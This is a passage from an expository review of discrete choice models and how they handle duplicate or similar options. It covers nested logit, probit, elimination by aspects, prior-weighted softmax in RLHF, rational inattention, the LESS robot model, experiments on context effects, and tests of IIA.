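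A designer who uses nested logit to control an agent has no behaviour from which to estimate k, and so must choose it. Setting k near 0 removes the bonus for copies, but both ways of doing this have a drawback. If the designer lowers μ, the agent gives less weight to value when it picks a nest, and at μ = 0 it would be as likely to pick a nest of useless responses as a nest of good ones. If the designer raises β instead, the agent takes the best version in each nest almost every time. At μ = 1 and k = 0.1, it chooses a paraphrase that is better by 0.2 over its neighbour with odds of 7.4 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 under softmax at β = 1. This doesn't matter for exact copies, but for near-duplicates it means losing variety in wording.

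One simple version lowers k to 0 by raising β. The value of a nest is then the value of its best member, and choice between nests is ordinary softmax. McFadden describes John Quigley's study of housing in Pittsburgh, which worked this way with housing types as the nests. Quigley first found the best dwelling of each type for each household, so he could then fit ordinary softmax to the types.

### Probit and mixed logit

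Probit gives every option a normally distributed random term and lets the analyst set any pattern of correlation among the terms. The 8:15 departure's term can be strongly correlated with those of both its neighbours, because options don't have to fall into groups. The earlier table of correlated buses came from a probit model.

This flexibility requires many more parameters. Only differences between random terms affect choice, and their overall scale is arbitrary, so the variances and correlations take two free parameters for three options and 54 for eleven. The choice probabilities also have no simple formula in general. With eleven options, each probability is a ten-dimensional integral, which analysts usually approximate by drawing the random terms many times and counting how often each option is chosen.

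A table of correlations estimated from old choices can't predict what happens when the blue bus is introduced, because nobody has yet chosen or rejected it. The usual solution is to derive the correlations from the options' features. If some people care more about comfort than others, the utilities of two equally comfortable options rise and fall together across people. Wise and Hausman used varying tastes like these in their probit model. The blue bus has the same recorded features as the red one, so the model gives the two highly correlated utilities as soon as the blue bus is introduced.

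Mixed logit combines varying tastes with softmax. Each person, or each occasion, has a set of tastes t, which determines the values v_t, and the analyst averages the softmax probabilities over the distribution of t:

P(a | S) = average over t of [exp(v_t(a)) / (sum of exp(v_t(b)) over every b in S)].

The town of car lovers and bus lovers was a mixed logit with two kinds of taste. If each half chose its favourite with odds of 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the car's share with two buses would be 49% instead of 44%. People with strong tastes rarely switch from car to bus because a second bus is added, so stronger tastes bring the car's share closer to one half. The share stays below one half because each person still follows softmax, so the second bus always takes some probability from the car.

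Mixed logit, a mixture of Luce's rule, can approximate any random utility model over a finite set of options as closely as we like, including nested logit and probit. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) prove this in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*. But the proof only shows that a suitable mixture exists, and an analyst can easily choose an unsuitable one. If the analyst lets only the importance of price vary between people, and the car costs the same as each of the two buses, everyone in the model sees three equal options. The car's share is then one third, as under softmax.

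### Elimination by aspects

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different kind of model, in which people narrow down their options by their features, which he called aspects. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with stronger aspects more likely to be picked, and rejects every option that lacks it, repeating this until one option is left. An aspect that all the remaining options share has no effect, because it doesn't eliminate any of them.

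For a set of options S, let u(x) be the strength of aspect x, and let U be the total strength of the aspects that some but not all options in S have. Then

P(a | S) = sum over a's aspects x of [u(x)/U] · P(a | the options in S that have x),

where the sum leaves out aspects that every option in S has.

If "car" and "bus" each have a strength of 1, and "red" and "blue" each have a strength of 0.1, the total is 2.2. The chooser takes the car only if "car" comes up first, so the car's probability is 1/2.2, or 45%. Applying Luce's rule to the sum of each option's aspects would give the car a weight of 1 and each bus a weight of 1.1, so the car's probability would be 31%. Under elimination by aspects, the car's share approaches one half as the colours become less important, so the model handles both near-duplicates and exact duplicates.

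*Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, applies the model to a choice between a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the same Paris trip plus a dollar. Paris and Rome each have a strength of 1,000, and the dollar has a strength of 1. Someone comparing Rome with Paris plus a dollar chooses Paris with probability 1001/2001, just over one half. Someone comparing the two Paris trips always chooses the one with the dollar, because the dollar is the only aspect that separates them. Luce's rule can't produce both results, because Rome and plain Paris are equally strong and it would therefore give Paris plus a dollar the same 1001/2001 probability against either.

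The certainty of that last choice is a weakness when fitting real data, because the model gives probability zero to even one person absent-mindedly taking plain Paris. The model can also need many aspects, since any group of options might share one. Eleven options have 2,046 possible groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all eleven.

Tversky described choice as a process of elimination, without using random utilities, and for a long time there was no known theory of the model's random errors. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derived the model by giving each aspect an independent random utility with an extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. Multinomial logit is the special case in which every option has a single aspect that no other option shares. The first aspect selected then determines the choice, and the formula above becomes Luce's rule.

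### The attribute rule

In the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, the chooser also picks a feature first, but she does so only once. She then picks among the options that have it. Each attribute x has a value w(x), and each option a has x with some intensity η(x, a), which is 0 if the option lacks it. The rule is

P(a | S) = sum over a's attributes x of [w(x)/W(S)] · [η(x, a) / (sum of η(x, b) over every b in S)],

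where W(S) is the total value of the attributes that at least one option in S has. An attribute counts once in W(S), however many options have it.

Gul and colleagues use an example with three buses of different colours and a train. "Bus" has value 3, "train" has value 2, and every intensity equals 1. When one bus competes with the train, the bus is chosen with probability 3/5. When all three buses are available, "bus" still gets 3/5, split equally among them, so each bus gets 1/5 and the train keeps 2/5. The train is then chosen more often than any single bus, even though each bus beats the train in a pair. With the same values, Luce's rule would give the train only 2/11, or 18%, when all four options are available.

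Options can also overlap partly. Suppose airline R flies to two equally attractive destinations, airline S only to the first and airline T only to the second, and the traveller doesn't care which airline she uses. When only R and S are available, she chooses between them with equal probability if she wants the first destination, and has to take R if she wants the second. She wants each destination half the time, so R gets 3/4. R also gets 3/4 against T, but 1/2 when all three are available. To match the pairs, Luce's rule needs weights of 3, 1 and 1 for R, S and T, which would give R 3/5 when all three are available.

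Elimination by aspects can't reproduce the airline example, even approximately. If only the destinations matter, the first one doesn't help a traveller choose between R and S, because both fly there. She keeps eliminating until the second destination comes up, which only R serves, so she always takes R. Attribute rules, however, can approximate every case of elimination by aspects.

Both models take a list of features as given in these examples, but Gul and colleagues want to infer the list from choices. They call two sets of options duplicates if swapping one set for the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else. By this definition, S and T together are a duplicate of R. The definition doesn't depend on physical resemblance, so a red bus is a duplicate of a red train if a traveller chooses by colour alone. Their main theorem uses two conditions. The first is that duplicates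 never affect the odds of unrelated options, and the second is that the chooser's other choices satisfy a weaker form of Luce's condition that applies only between options with no overlap. Given sufficiently varied options, a chooser meets both conditions if and only if they follow an attribute rule.

For each attribute, that supply must include several options that have only that attribute, which is a demanding requirement. Without such options, different lists of attributes can fit the same choices, so the analyst has to assume a list. The analyst must also assume the nests in cross-nested logit. Gul and colleagues further point out that an attribute in their rule has the same value in every choice set, whereas the probability that cross-nested logit gives to a nest depends on which of its members are present.

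A fixed value per attribute makes the rule easy to interpret but insensitive to quality. If a much slower bus replaces the original and still has only the attribute "bus", the train's share doesn't change. To make the slow bus less popular, the analyst has to add a separate attribute for speed, whereas in nested logit the value of the bus nest would fall automatically. Exact sharing of attributes also suits categories better than measurements, since two robot paths a millimetre apart may have no exact values in common. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) replaces exact sharing with a graded measure of similarity.

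Gul and colleagues extend the rule to choices made in several steps, where duplicates arise even if the final outcomes are all different. Suppose a diner can eat at home or go to a restaurant that serves pasta, curry and pizza, and she likes all four meals equally. Under entropy-regularised softmax, the restaurant counts as three options, so she eats at home with probability 1/4. If a second restaurant opens that serves only pasta and curry, it counts as two more options, and the probability of eating at home falls to 1/6 even though it offers no new meals. Under the attribute rule, the attributes of each choice are the meals it can lead to, and the probability stays at 1/4.

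In the sequential version, removing an option from the last round can make a person more likely to end up with it. A guest who likes tea and coffee equally gets three chances to take one or the other, and can wait until the last. If both are available every time, she ends up with tea half the time. If the last round offers only coffee, her probability of having tea rises to 13/24, or about 54%. She has less reason to put off choosing tea, and this outweighs losing the chance to choose it in the last round.

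### Softmax with a reference policy

A designer can also keep the exponential and give each option a starting weight, as in the last step of RLHF:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(β·v(a)).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, and the odds of option a over option b are their odds under π₀ multiplied by exp(β·(v(a) − v(b))). Pitis notes that this prior-weighted softmax still satisfies Luce's axiom, with π₀(a)·exp(β·v(a)) as the weight of option a.

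Whether duplicates matter depends entirely on π₀. In the eleven-response example, a uniform reference policy again puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases. A reference policy that gives 1/2 to the distinct response and 1/20 to each paraphrase puts 50% on them. For a new copy not to draw probability from the other options, it has to take its starting weight from the option it copies. If the red bus starts with 1/2 and half of that moves to the blue bus, the odds of car to red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, as they should. This violates IIA because the starting weights depend on what else is on the list.

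A common approach is to divide one share among similar options. The LESS model does this when a robot predicts what people will do, and clone-robust weighting does something similar for responses in preference data. Transition entropy avoids the need to divide shares by rewarding an agent for varied outcomes rather than varied actions.

Dividing a starting share among similar options lets the designer use one β both within and between groups. Unlike with nested logit, the designer can then remove the bonus for copies without forcing the agent to always take the best version. The disadvantage is that a poor version lowers its group's total probability. Suppose two distinct responses are each worth 1, with equal starting shares, and β = 1. If a garbled paraphrase of the first, worth 0, is added and takes half of the first response's starting share, the combined probability of the first response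 and its paraphrase falls from 50% to 41%. In nested logit, adding a member to a nest never lowers the nest's total probability.

In RLHF, the reference policy is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible wording. If this model puts 30% of its probability on one meaning and 70% on another, and the reward model scores all the wordings equally, the solution keeps these totals, whether the first meaning has two wordings or two thousand. So RLHF does not automatically favour a meaning that can be worded in many ways, but it preserves any imbalance in the starting model, for example towards a stock answer that appeared often in its training data. If the system outputs the single most probable wording instead of sampling, a meaning with many wordings is at a disadvantage. For example, a meaning with 60% spread evenly over six wordings has only 10% on each, so it loses to a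 meaning with 40% on one wording.

Giving duplicates extra probability can also be correct. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search that produces prior-weighted softmax. An agent with too many options to examine draws one at random from π₀ and accepts it with probability exp(β·(v(a) − v*)), where v* is usually the highest value possible. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In a simulation with a million options, the agent's results depended on β and the spread of values. The number of options made no difference as long as that spread stayed the same, so copying every option once would change nothing. Copying only one option would make the agent draw it more often. For example, a shopper who takes the first acceptable jar from a shelf will buy more of a brand that fills half the shelf.

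### Choosers who pay for information

A reference policy can also come from the chooser's own beliefs. In 2015 Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, modelled someone who doesn't know what each option is worth and can find out at a cost. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in her uncertainty, measured as entropy. She may ask any questions she likes, in any detail, and she chooses them to maximise her expected payoff minus the cost. Her choices then follow

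P(a) = p(a)·exp(v(a)/λ) / (sum of p(b)·exp(v(b)/λ) over every b in S).

This is prior-weighted softmax with β = 1/λ. The weight p(a) is her average probability of choosing a across all the payoffs she thought possible before she asked anything. If her beliefs don't distinguish between the options at all, the weights are equal and she follows plain softmax.

Matějka and McKay prove that such a chooser ignores duplicates, provided she knows beforehand that their payoffs are equal, even if she doesn't know what the payoffs are. Moving probability between two identical buses changes neither her payoff nor what she needs to find out, so her best strategy gives them the same total probability as a single bus. Suppose λ = 1 and her prior beliefs are symmetric between car and bus. On a day when the bus is worth 1 and the car 0, she takes the bus 73% of the time. If identical red and blue buses replace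 the single bus, she still takes a bus 73% of the time, whereas softmax would give the two buses a total of 84%.

The result depends on her knowing which options are duplicates. If she knew that two of three services were identical but not which two, her beliefs would be symmetric across all three. The weights would then be equal, and she would follow plain softmax, which gives duplicates extra probability. Debreu's objection therefore doesn't apply to a commuter who recognises the blue bus, but it could apply to one reading an unfamiliar list of service numbers.

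Under rational inattention, adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which is impossible in any random utility model. Suppose a traveller can take a train or a ferry, and the ferry is slightly better in calm weather but much worse in wind. Checking the forecast isn't worth the trouble, so she takes the train. Now add a sailing boat, which is excellent in wind and useless without it. The forecast becomes worth checking, and on calm days she takes the ferry.

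The weights in this model are not always unique. For example, the commuter could divide the buses' share between red and blue in any proportion without being worse off. Engh (2025), in *Inattention to States and Characteristics*, derives a weighted softmax in which the probabilities are unique and every option has a positive probability of being chosen. His agent must spend effort to learn about the options' characteristics, such as whether an insurance contract has high coverage, and about her own circumstances, such as her risk of a loss.

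### Reasons to keep softmax

Softmax requires only the values and β, and calculating it takes one sum. All these models require additional information, and if that information is wrong, they can give worse results than softmax. The program that nested ten different correct answers gave each of them 5%, when plain softmax would have given each 9%. A more elaborate model is unnecessary if a list has no near-duplicates, or if someone can merge the few exact copies by hand.

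IIA also lets an analyst work with a small part of a long list. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much buyers care about price and commuting time in a city with 50,000 homes for sale. McFadden showed that if buyers follow softmax, the analyst can record each buyer's choice and a few other homes drawn at random, fit softmax to those short lists, and get estimates that approach the true values as the number of buyers grows. The method relies on the odds between two homes being the same in the short list as in the full one. In nested logit, those odds usually differ because the value of a nest depends on all its members.

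A softmax agent is easy to extend for the same reason. With nested logit, an engineer who adds an action has to decide which nest it belongs to, and the addition changes the odds between that nest's existing actions and every action outside it. With k = 0.5, each of the ten paraphrases has odds of 0.32 to 1 against the distinct response, and adding an eleventh lowers those odds to 0.30 to 1. A similarity correction is supposed to have this effect, but it means the engineer can no longer test each addition on its own.

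These drawbacks may partly explain why language model training still relies on softmax. In July 2026 Pitis wrote that, to his knowledge, RLHF with nested or cross-nested preferences was still an open direction. In a reward model, the formula would change only slightly. For two responses in different nests, nested logit gives the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry, with μ as the inverse temperature. For two responses in the same nest, it uses the higher β, so a small quality difference between two paraphrases would produce a clearer preference than the same difference between two unrelated answers. Sorting millions of free-text responses into nests would be harder than changing the formula.

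## Experiments with people choosing among similar options

Nested logit implies that the same difference in value affects choices more when two options are similar than when they are unlike, as in the example of the fast and slow buses. Researchers can test this by offering people only two options at a time, and psychologists did so in the 1960s, before nested logit existed. In 1972 Tversky tested how adding a similar third option changes people's choices. Roboticists studied this question in 2020 by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle when one side had more paths than the other.

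### Choices between two options

In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo had people compare geometric figures. For a given difference between two figures, people picked the correct one more often when the figures were otherwise alike. Other psychologists found the same pattern when people compared patches of colour, gambles or famous people. Softmax can't produce this pattern, because its odds for a pair depend only on the difference in value.

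Tversky and Russo also proved a theorem about choices between pairs, which Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers discuss in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006). Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if people choose a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, they choose a over c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. By the theorem, this condition is equivalent to a weak form of IIA, in which an option that does better than another against one rival must do at least as well as it against every other rival. Any rule that gives each option a fixed strength, and makes choice depend only on the strengths, has to satisfy both conditions, so a violation counts against all such rules, including softmax.

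Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno ran a well-known test in 1971, using options that fall into obvious groups. As R Documentation's *Choice among Celebrities* describes, they showed 234 people pairs of names drawn from three politicians, three athletes and three actresses, and asked which of the two they would rather spend an hour talking to. Rieskamp and colleagues report that 46% of the possible triplets violated strong stochastic transitivity, or about 39 of the 84 that nine names allow. Two earlier studies of choices between gambles had found rates of 25% and 26%.

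I would not draw strong conclusions from the raw counts. If people like three celebrities about equally, sampling error alone will often put the percentages in the wrong order. Rumelhart and Greeno's figures also combine the choices of many people, and a mixture of politics fans and film fans can violate the condition even if each person satisfies it.

The pattern of the violations is more informative. Rieskamp and colleagues give an example with three gambles of nearly equal expected value:

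| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires that they prefer A to C at least 72% of the time, and softmax, which multiplies the odds, predicts 79%. They actually preferred A to C 51% of the time. The experimenters had asked how strongly people preferred one gamble to the other, and the review converts the answers to these percentages. Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini's explanation is that people focus on the prizes when comparing B and C, because the chances of winning are similar, and $17.50 looks much better than $9.70.

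Nested logit can't fit these three percentages either, if we take them at face value. Whichever two gambles share a nest, someone who values B above C should choose A over C more often than A over B, but people chose A over B more often. Similarity seems to have changed how much weight people gave to the prizes, as well as how correlated the gambles' random terms were.

A difference in risk can have a similar effect. In a 1985 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, people chose between a certain amount of money and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but one typically varied by 5 cents and the other by 50. When the alternative was a certain loss of 1 cent, people chose the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk gamble 56% of the time. When it was a certain gain of 1 cent, the figures were 30% and 50%. Softmax can't produce both results with fixed values for the two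 gambles, because people chose the low-risk gamble more often than the high-risk one in the first case and less often in the second. Busemeyer and James Townsend argued that people notice a difference of 1 cent more easily when the gamble's outcomes vary little. Probit can represent this by giving the high-risk gamble a more variable random term.

### Adding a third option

Tversky predicted in 1972 that the similarity effect would appear in both directions. If x and y are similar and z is different, adding y should reduce x's share proportionally more than z's, and adding x should reduce y's share proportionally more than z's. He tested individuals, who each made the same kinds of choice repeatedly. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) reports that the effect appeared in all eight people who chose among gambles, six of eight who chose among candidates for scholarships, and three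 of eight who made a perceptual judgement. If each person were equally likely to lean toward the effect or against it, the chance of all eight showing it would be 1 in 256, but the chance of six or more showing it would be 14%, so the gambles provide most of the evidence. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, adds that much of Tversky's evidence supports only half of his prediction at a time, with either x losing share to y or y losing share to x, but not both.

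Adding an option that isn't a duplicate can have two other effects that violate IIA. In the attraction effect, the new option resembles an existing one but is clearly worse, and it makes the existing one more popular. Suppose a buyer can't decide between a cheap, poor car and an expensive, good one. Adding a third car that is slightly worse than the good one and costs slightly more can lead her to choose the good one. Marketing researchers discovered this effect in 1982 and call an option like the third car a decoy.

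In the compromise effect, adding a more extreme option makes an existing option more attractive by turning it into the middle one. Itamar Simonson asked people to choose among three cameras that differed in quality and price. They were roughly indifferent between any two, but when offered all three they chose the middle one more often than either extreme. Tversky and Simonson explained this by loss aversion, because the middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with the others, whereas each extreme has a large disadvantage compared with the opposite extreme.

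Trueblood et al. tested for all three effects in one simple task. Students saw three rectangles on a screen and picked the one with the largest area, with height and width in place of price and quality. Each student made 720 choices without feedback. On a quarter to a half of the trials, one rectangle was clearly the largest, which let the experimenters check that students were paying attention. On the other trials, the two main rectangles had equal areas, and the experimenters designed the third to make students more likely to choose one of them, varying which one across trials.

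| Effect | The third rectangle | Students after exclusions | Share showing the effect | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Similar to one main rectangle and about as large | 62 | 69% | 0.006 |
| Attraction (strongest decoy) | Similar to one main rectangle but smaller | 49 | 69% | < 0.001 |
| Compromise | Makes one main rectangle the middle one | 59 | 66% | 0.054 |

The strongest decoy drew only 3 or 4% of choices, yet it changed the odds between the other two rectangles. The effect was largest when the decoy was worse than its neighbour on the dimension where the neighbour was already weak. A decoy that was worse on the neighbour's strong dimension had no significant effect.

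Random utility models can produce the similarity effect, but not the attraction effect in its original form, in which adding a decoy to a pair of options makes one of them more likely to be chosen than before. Rational inattention allows such an increase. Trueblood et al. compared only sets of three, so their attraction result violates IIA but does not show that a decoy raised any rectangle above its share in a pair. The compromise effect also has a mild form, in which the middle option gains only relative to its rivals. Random utility models can produce this form, but Rieskamp and colleagues prove that elimination by aspects cannot. The model that Tversky and Simonson built for the compromise effect cannot produce the similarity effect.

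An exact copy is neither worse than the original nor more extreme, so there is no reason to expect it to cause attraction or compromise. The effect of a near-duplicate is harder to predict. A blue bus that is five minutes slower than the red one is a similar option, which should take passengers mostly from the red bus, but it is also a decoy, which could make the red bus more popular. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that predictions for such cases can contradict each other, and argue that researchers should say whether they claim an effect will happen or only that it can.

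### How reliable the effects are

Some experiments have failed to find these three effects or have found them reversed. Davis-Stober and colleagues summarise a 2021 review by Mikhail Spektor and coworkers, who attribute the mixed results to three features of the experiments. A layout that encourages people to compare one attribute at a time can give different results from one that encourages them to consider one option at a time, and some effects change direction. The effects are also more robust when people have time to think, and they appear more reliably when the options have clear, comparable attributes, such as sums of money, than when they are abstract shapes. Spektor's 2018 experiments with rectangles reversed one of the effects, so the rectangle results in the table are less secure than their p-values suggest.

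Adding a similar but worse option can make people choose the better one less often or more often. In *Categorization with multiple items*, people picked which of two or three items most likely belonged to a category they had learned. When the items varied in one dimension, a similar, slightly worse item seemed to make the better one less popular. When they varied in two dimensions, there was a small attraction effect, in which the better item became more popular, but this may only reflect where the items appeared on the screen.

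The mild versions of the effects have much firmer support than the strong versions, which require an option's probability to rise when another option is added. In an experiment that asked people to choose from every possible subset of a list, William McCausland and coworkers found strong evidence against random utility in only 4 of 141 participants. So a random utility model with suitable correlations may be good enough for most people, even though softmax isn't.

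### The LESS model

Robots that predict people's movements face an extreme version of the duplicates problem, because a person can walk or reach along a continuum of slightly different paths. The LESS model of Bobu and colleagues deals with this by dividing each path's softmax weight by the density of similar paths around it:

P(a | S) ∝ exp(β·v(a)) / D(a),

where D(a) is the sum of s(a, b) over every path b in S, including a itself. For a continuum of paths, the sum becomes an integral. The similarity s(a, b) depends on the distance d between the features of the two paths, such as their length or how close they pass to an obstacle:

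s(a, b) = exp(−d²/(2σ²)) / (σ·√(2π)).

This function is called the kernel. Its bandwidth, σ, sets how far apart two paths can be and still count as similar. If a path appears n times on the list and no other path is close to it, each copy has n times the density of an isolated path, so the copies together get the weight of one path.

The correction for near-duplicates weakens as the distance between them grows. Suppose a car and two buses have equal value, and the car's features are far from those of either bus. The car gets 48% of choices when the buses are half a bandwidth apart, 45% at one bandwidth, and 36% at two, which is not much above the one third it gets under softmax.

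The bandwidth σ matters because both extremes lead back to softmax. If σ is huge, every path is similar to every other, so all the densities are equal. If σ is tiny, each path is similar only to itself, so the densities are again equal except where paths have exact copies. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that maximises the sum of ln D(a) over a sample of paths, the usual way of picking the density that makes the sample most probable. As printed, this sum has no maximum, because each path's similarity to itself, 1/(σ·√(2π)), grows without limit as σ shrinks. The standard remedy is to leave each path out of its own density when choosing σ, and they presumably did this or searched only a limited range.

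LESS also becomes softmax whenever only two options are available, a property the paper doesn't discuss. Similarity is symmetric, so the two options have the same density, and the densities cancel. LESS therefore can't explain why people choose more decisively between similar figures or gambles. It also can't produce the attraction effect, because adding a worse option close to the red bus raises the density there and lowers the red bus's odds against the car.

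### The path around the obstacle

To test LESS on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The workers had to choose a short path from start to goal that avoided the obstacle. One group saw a path to the left and a mirror-image path to the right. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns. Both groups also saw a bad path through the obstacle as an attention check, which three people failed.

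With one path on each side, 47.5% of people went left. This gave the experimenters the relative value of left and right without guessing what people cared about. Softmax then predicts that 23% will go left when there are three right-hand paths. LESS, with a density of three on the right and one on the left, predicts 47.5% again. The observed share was 41%. A chi-square test rejected the softmax prediction (χ² = 6.27, N = 37, p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4).

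Failing to reject LESS doesn't show that it is right, so the researchers also estimated how far the true split could be from each model's prediction. It could be up to about 16 percentage points from LESS's prediction and 28 from softmax's, so the bound is fairly loose even for the better model. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

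The bigger problem is that the chi-square test treats 47.5% as an exact probability, when it is an estimate from a small group. Of the 77 people who passed the attention check, 37 saw three right-hand paths, so about 40 must have seen one. The percentages correspond to 19 of 40 people going left when there was one right-hand path and 15 of 37 when there were three. The calculation below uses these inferred counts and does not appear in the paper.

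Under softmax, adding two equally good right-hand paths should divide the odds of going left by 3. The odds fell from 19:21 to 15:22, a factor of only 1.3. On a log scale the shortfall is 0.82, with a standard error of 0.46 if we allow for error in both groups (z is about 1.8 and p about 0.08). The three right-hand paths together drew as many people as 1.3 separate paths would have, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.3. That interval includes both the 1 predicted by LESS and the 3 predicted by softmax. The result is closer to LESS's prediction but doesn't rule out softmax's, and a larger study could decide between them.

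Even a clear rejection would not show that any individual violates IIA, because each participant saw only one set of paths. Suppose everyone follows softmax, but some people favour the left path over any one right-hand path by 9 to 1, and the rest favour the right by the same odds. If we size the two groups so that 47.5% of people go left when there is one path on each side, then 37% go left when there are three on the right. That is about as close to 41% as the LESS prediction is. The two explanations give a robot similar forecasts for a stranger's choice, but different forecasts for the same person's later choices.

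### What a robot infers

Bobu and colleagues then used the models to infer what a person wants from the paths they take. They simulated people moving around two objects, with eight different preferences about staying close to the objects or away from them. For each preference they drew 150 sets of demonstrations from softmax and 150 from LESS, and gave every set to a robot that assumed softmax and to one that assumed LESS. The robot put more probability on the true preference when it assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations. We would expect this from any Bayesian method, but it does show that a robot that assumes LESS does worse if people in fact follow softmax.

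The density of similar paths explains the errors. When a person demonstrates a path that has many similar alternatives, softmax gives that path a low probability even under the correct preference, so the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a path with few similar alternatives, as in the earlier example of the commuter who took the car. If she takes the red bus instead, the first error occurs. Adding the blue bus to the robot's list of options reduces the evidence that she values buses 1 more than the car from a ratio of 1.46 to 1.27.

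In one simulated case, softmax's errors happened to help. Two demonstrations passed close to the lower object, in a crowded region of paths, and the others kept away from both objects, in a sparse region. The softmax robot nearly ignored the first two and correctly became confident that the person wanted to avoid both objects. The LESS robot weighted the demonstrations more equally and remained undecided. If the misleading paths had been in the sparse region instead, the softmax robot would have become confident in the wrong conclusion.

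LESS also depends on the robot using the right features to judge similarity. In another simulation, the simulated people judged similarity partly by each path's average position, which the robot didn't know about. LESS still did better than softmax, but Bobu and colleagues are cautious about this result because the simulated people chose according to LESS. If a hidden feature made every path look different to a person, her choices would be close to softmax and the robot's correction for similarity would be a mistake.

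In the last experiments, twelve people guided a real robot arm with seven joints by hand as it carried a coffee mug. They kept the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own bodies in the third. A computer can't list every path such an arm could take, so the robot compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. The experimenters drew ten samples of each size, from 10 paths up to 1,000, and measured how much the robot's inferences varied from sample to sample.

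When the robot learned from one demonstration at a time, LESS gave steadier conclusions than softmax in the laptop task with samples of 10, 30 and 100 paths, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task. In the task about people's own bodies, the difference was significant only with 1,000 paths. Softmax was steadier when the robot pooled all twelve people's demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few isolated demonstrations dominated the softmax inference each time, so it kept reaching the same answer.

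The experiment measured steadiness but couldn't check accuracy, because nobody knew the twelve people's true preferences. A method that always reached the same wrong conclusion would get a perfect score. The results support using LESS for a robot that has one demonstration and little computing time, but give no clear reason to prefer it when demonstrations are plentiful.

### Habits, comparisons and shifting similarity

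Later work by one of the LESS team took up people's consistency over time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who has walked to work by route A for four days, although route B is shorter. Softmax over paths still predicts route B on the fifth day, because with the rewards known it treats each day as a fresh draw. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax formula to whole policies instead, where a policy says what the person does in every situation:

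P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π)).

Here J(π) is the average total reward of policy π. The robot starts with this distribution and updates it after each observation, so after four days it predicts route A. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, the model predicted real players far better than ordinary softmax. It did about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate people.

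This would help with the obstacle if people have settled habits, since a robot that has seen someone go left would keep predicting that they will go left, however many paths lie on the right. The duplicates problem remains for someone the robot hasn't observed if the starting distribution treats copies as separate actions.

Economists have returned to the older finding about pairs. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) presents a model in which two options are easier to compare if they share features, for a given difference in value, or if one is close to being better in every respect. Measures of difficulty based on this model predict people's errors and inconsistencies in choices between two options. LESS omits this effect of similarity on ease of comparison, whereas nested logit includes a version of it.

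Applying any of these models requires knowing which options people regard as similar, and that can change from one occasion to the next. In six studies, Urminsky, in *Similarity in Context*, distinguished similarity in what things are made of from similarity in theme. People shifted in which kind they relied on, both over time and in response to cues in the situation. When Urminsky added an option intermediate between two others, this shift affected which of the two lost more of its share to the new option.

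## Statistical tests on choice data

An analyst who suspects that two options are duplicates can check by offering one to some people and both to others. Most analysts can't run such an experiment. They have only choices that someone else recorded, often from a single list of options. Statistical tests for such data often find violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives where none exist and miss real ones.

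### Offering a copy on purpose

Suppose people like A and B equally. The analyst assigns people at random to two groups, offers {A, B} to one and {A, B, copy of B} to the other, and compares the odds of A to the original B. Under IIA the odds are 1:1 in both groups. If people treat the copy as the same option, the odds in the second group are 2:1. With 160 people in each group, the expected counts are:

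| | A | B | Copy of B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80 | 80 | – | 1 |
| Three options, under IIA | 53 | 53 | 53 | 1 |
| Three options, perfect duplicate | 80 | 40 | 40 | 2 |

The test uses the difference between the two groups' log-odds. If A₁ and B₁ are the numbers choosing A and B in the first group, and A₂ and B₂ the numbers in the second, then

D = ln(A₂/B₂) − ln(A₁/B₁)

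standard error of D = √(1/A₁ + 1/B₁ + 1/A₂ + 1/B₂).

A Wald test divides an estimate by its standard error. At the 5% level, it rejects IIA if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For a perfect duplicate, D should be about ln(2), or 0.69. With n people per group, the four terms under the root add up to 2/n + 2/n + 2/n + 4/n, so the standard error is √(10/n). To detect the duplicate 80% of the time, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This gives n = 10 · (2.80/0.69)², or about 160 people per group.

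Luce considered a similar comparison in 1959. His rough calculation suggested that it would take thousands of choices, according to *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020). Both figures can be right, because the number needed depends on the size of the violation. Detecting a 10% change in the odds, rather than a doubling, takes roughly 8,600 people per group. For a near-duplicate, if people choose by nested logit with k = 0.5, the odds rise to 1.4:1, and detecting the change takes about 640 per group. The test also requires more people when one option is unpopular. If 90% choose A when only A and B are available, detecting a perfect duplicate of B takes about 530 per group.

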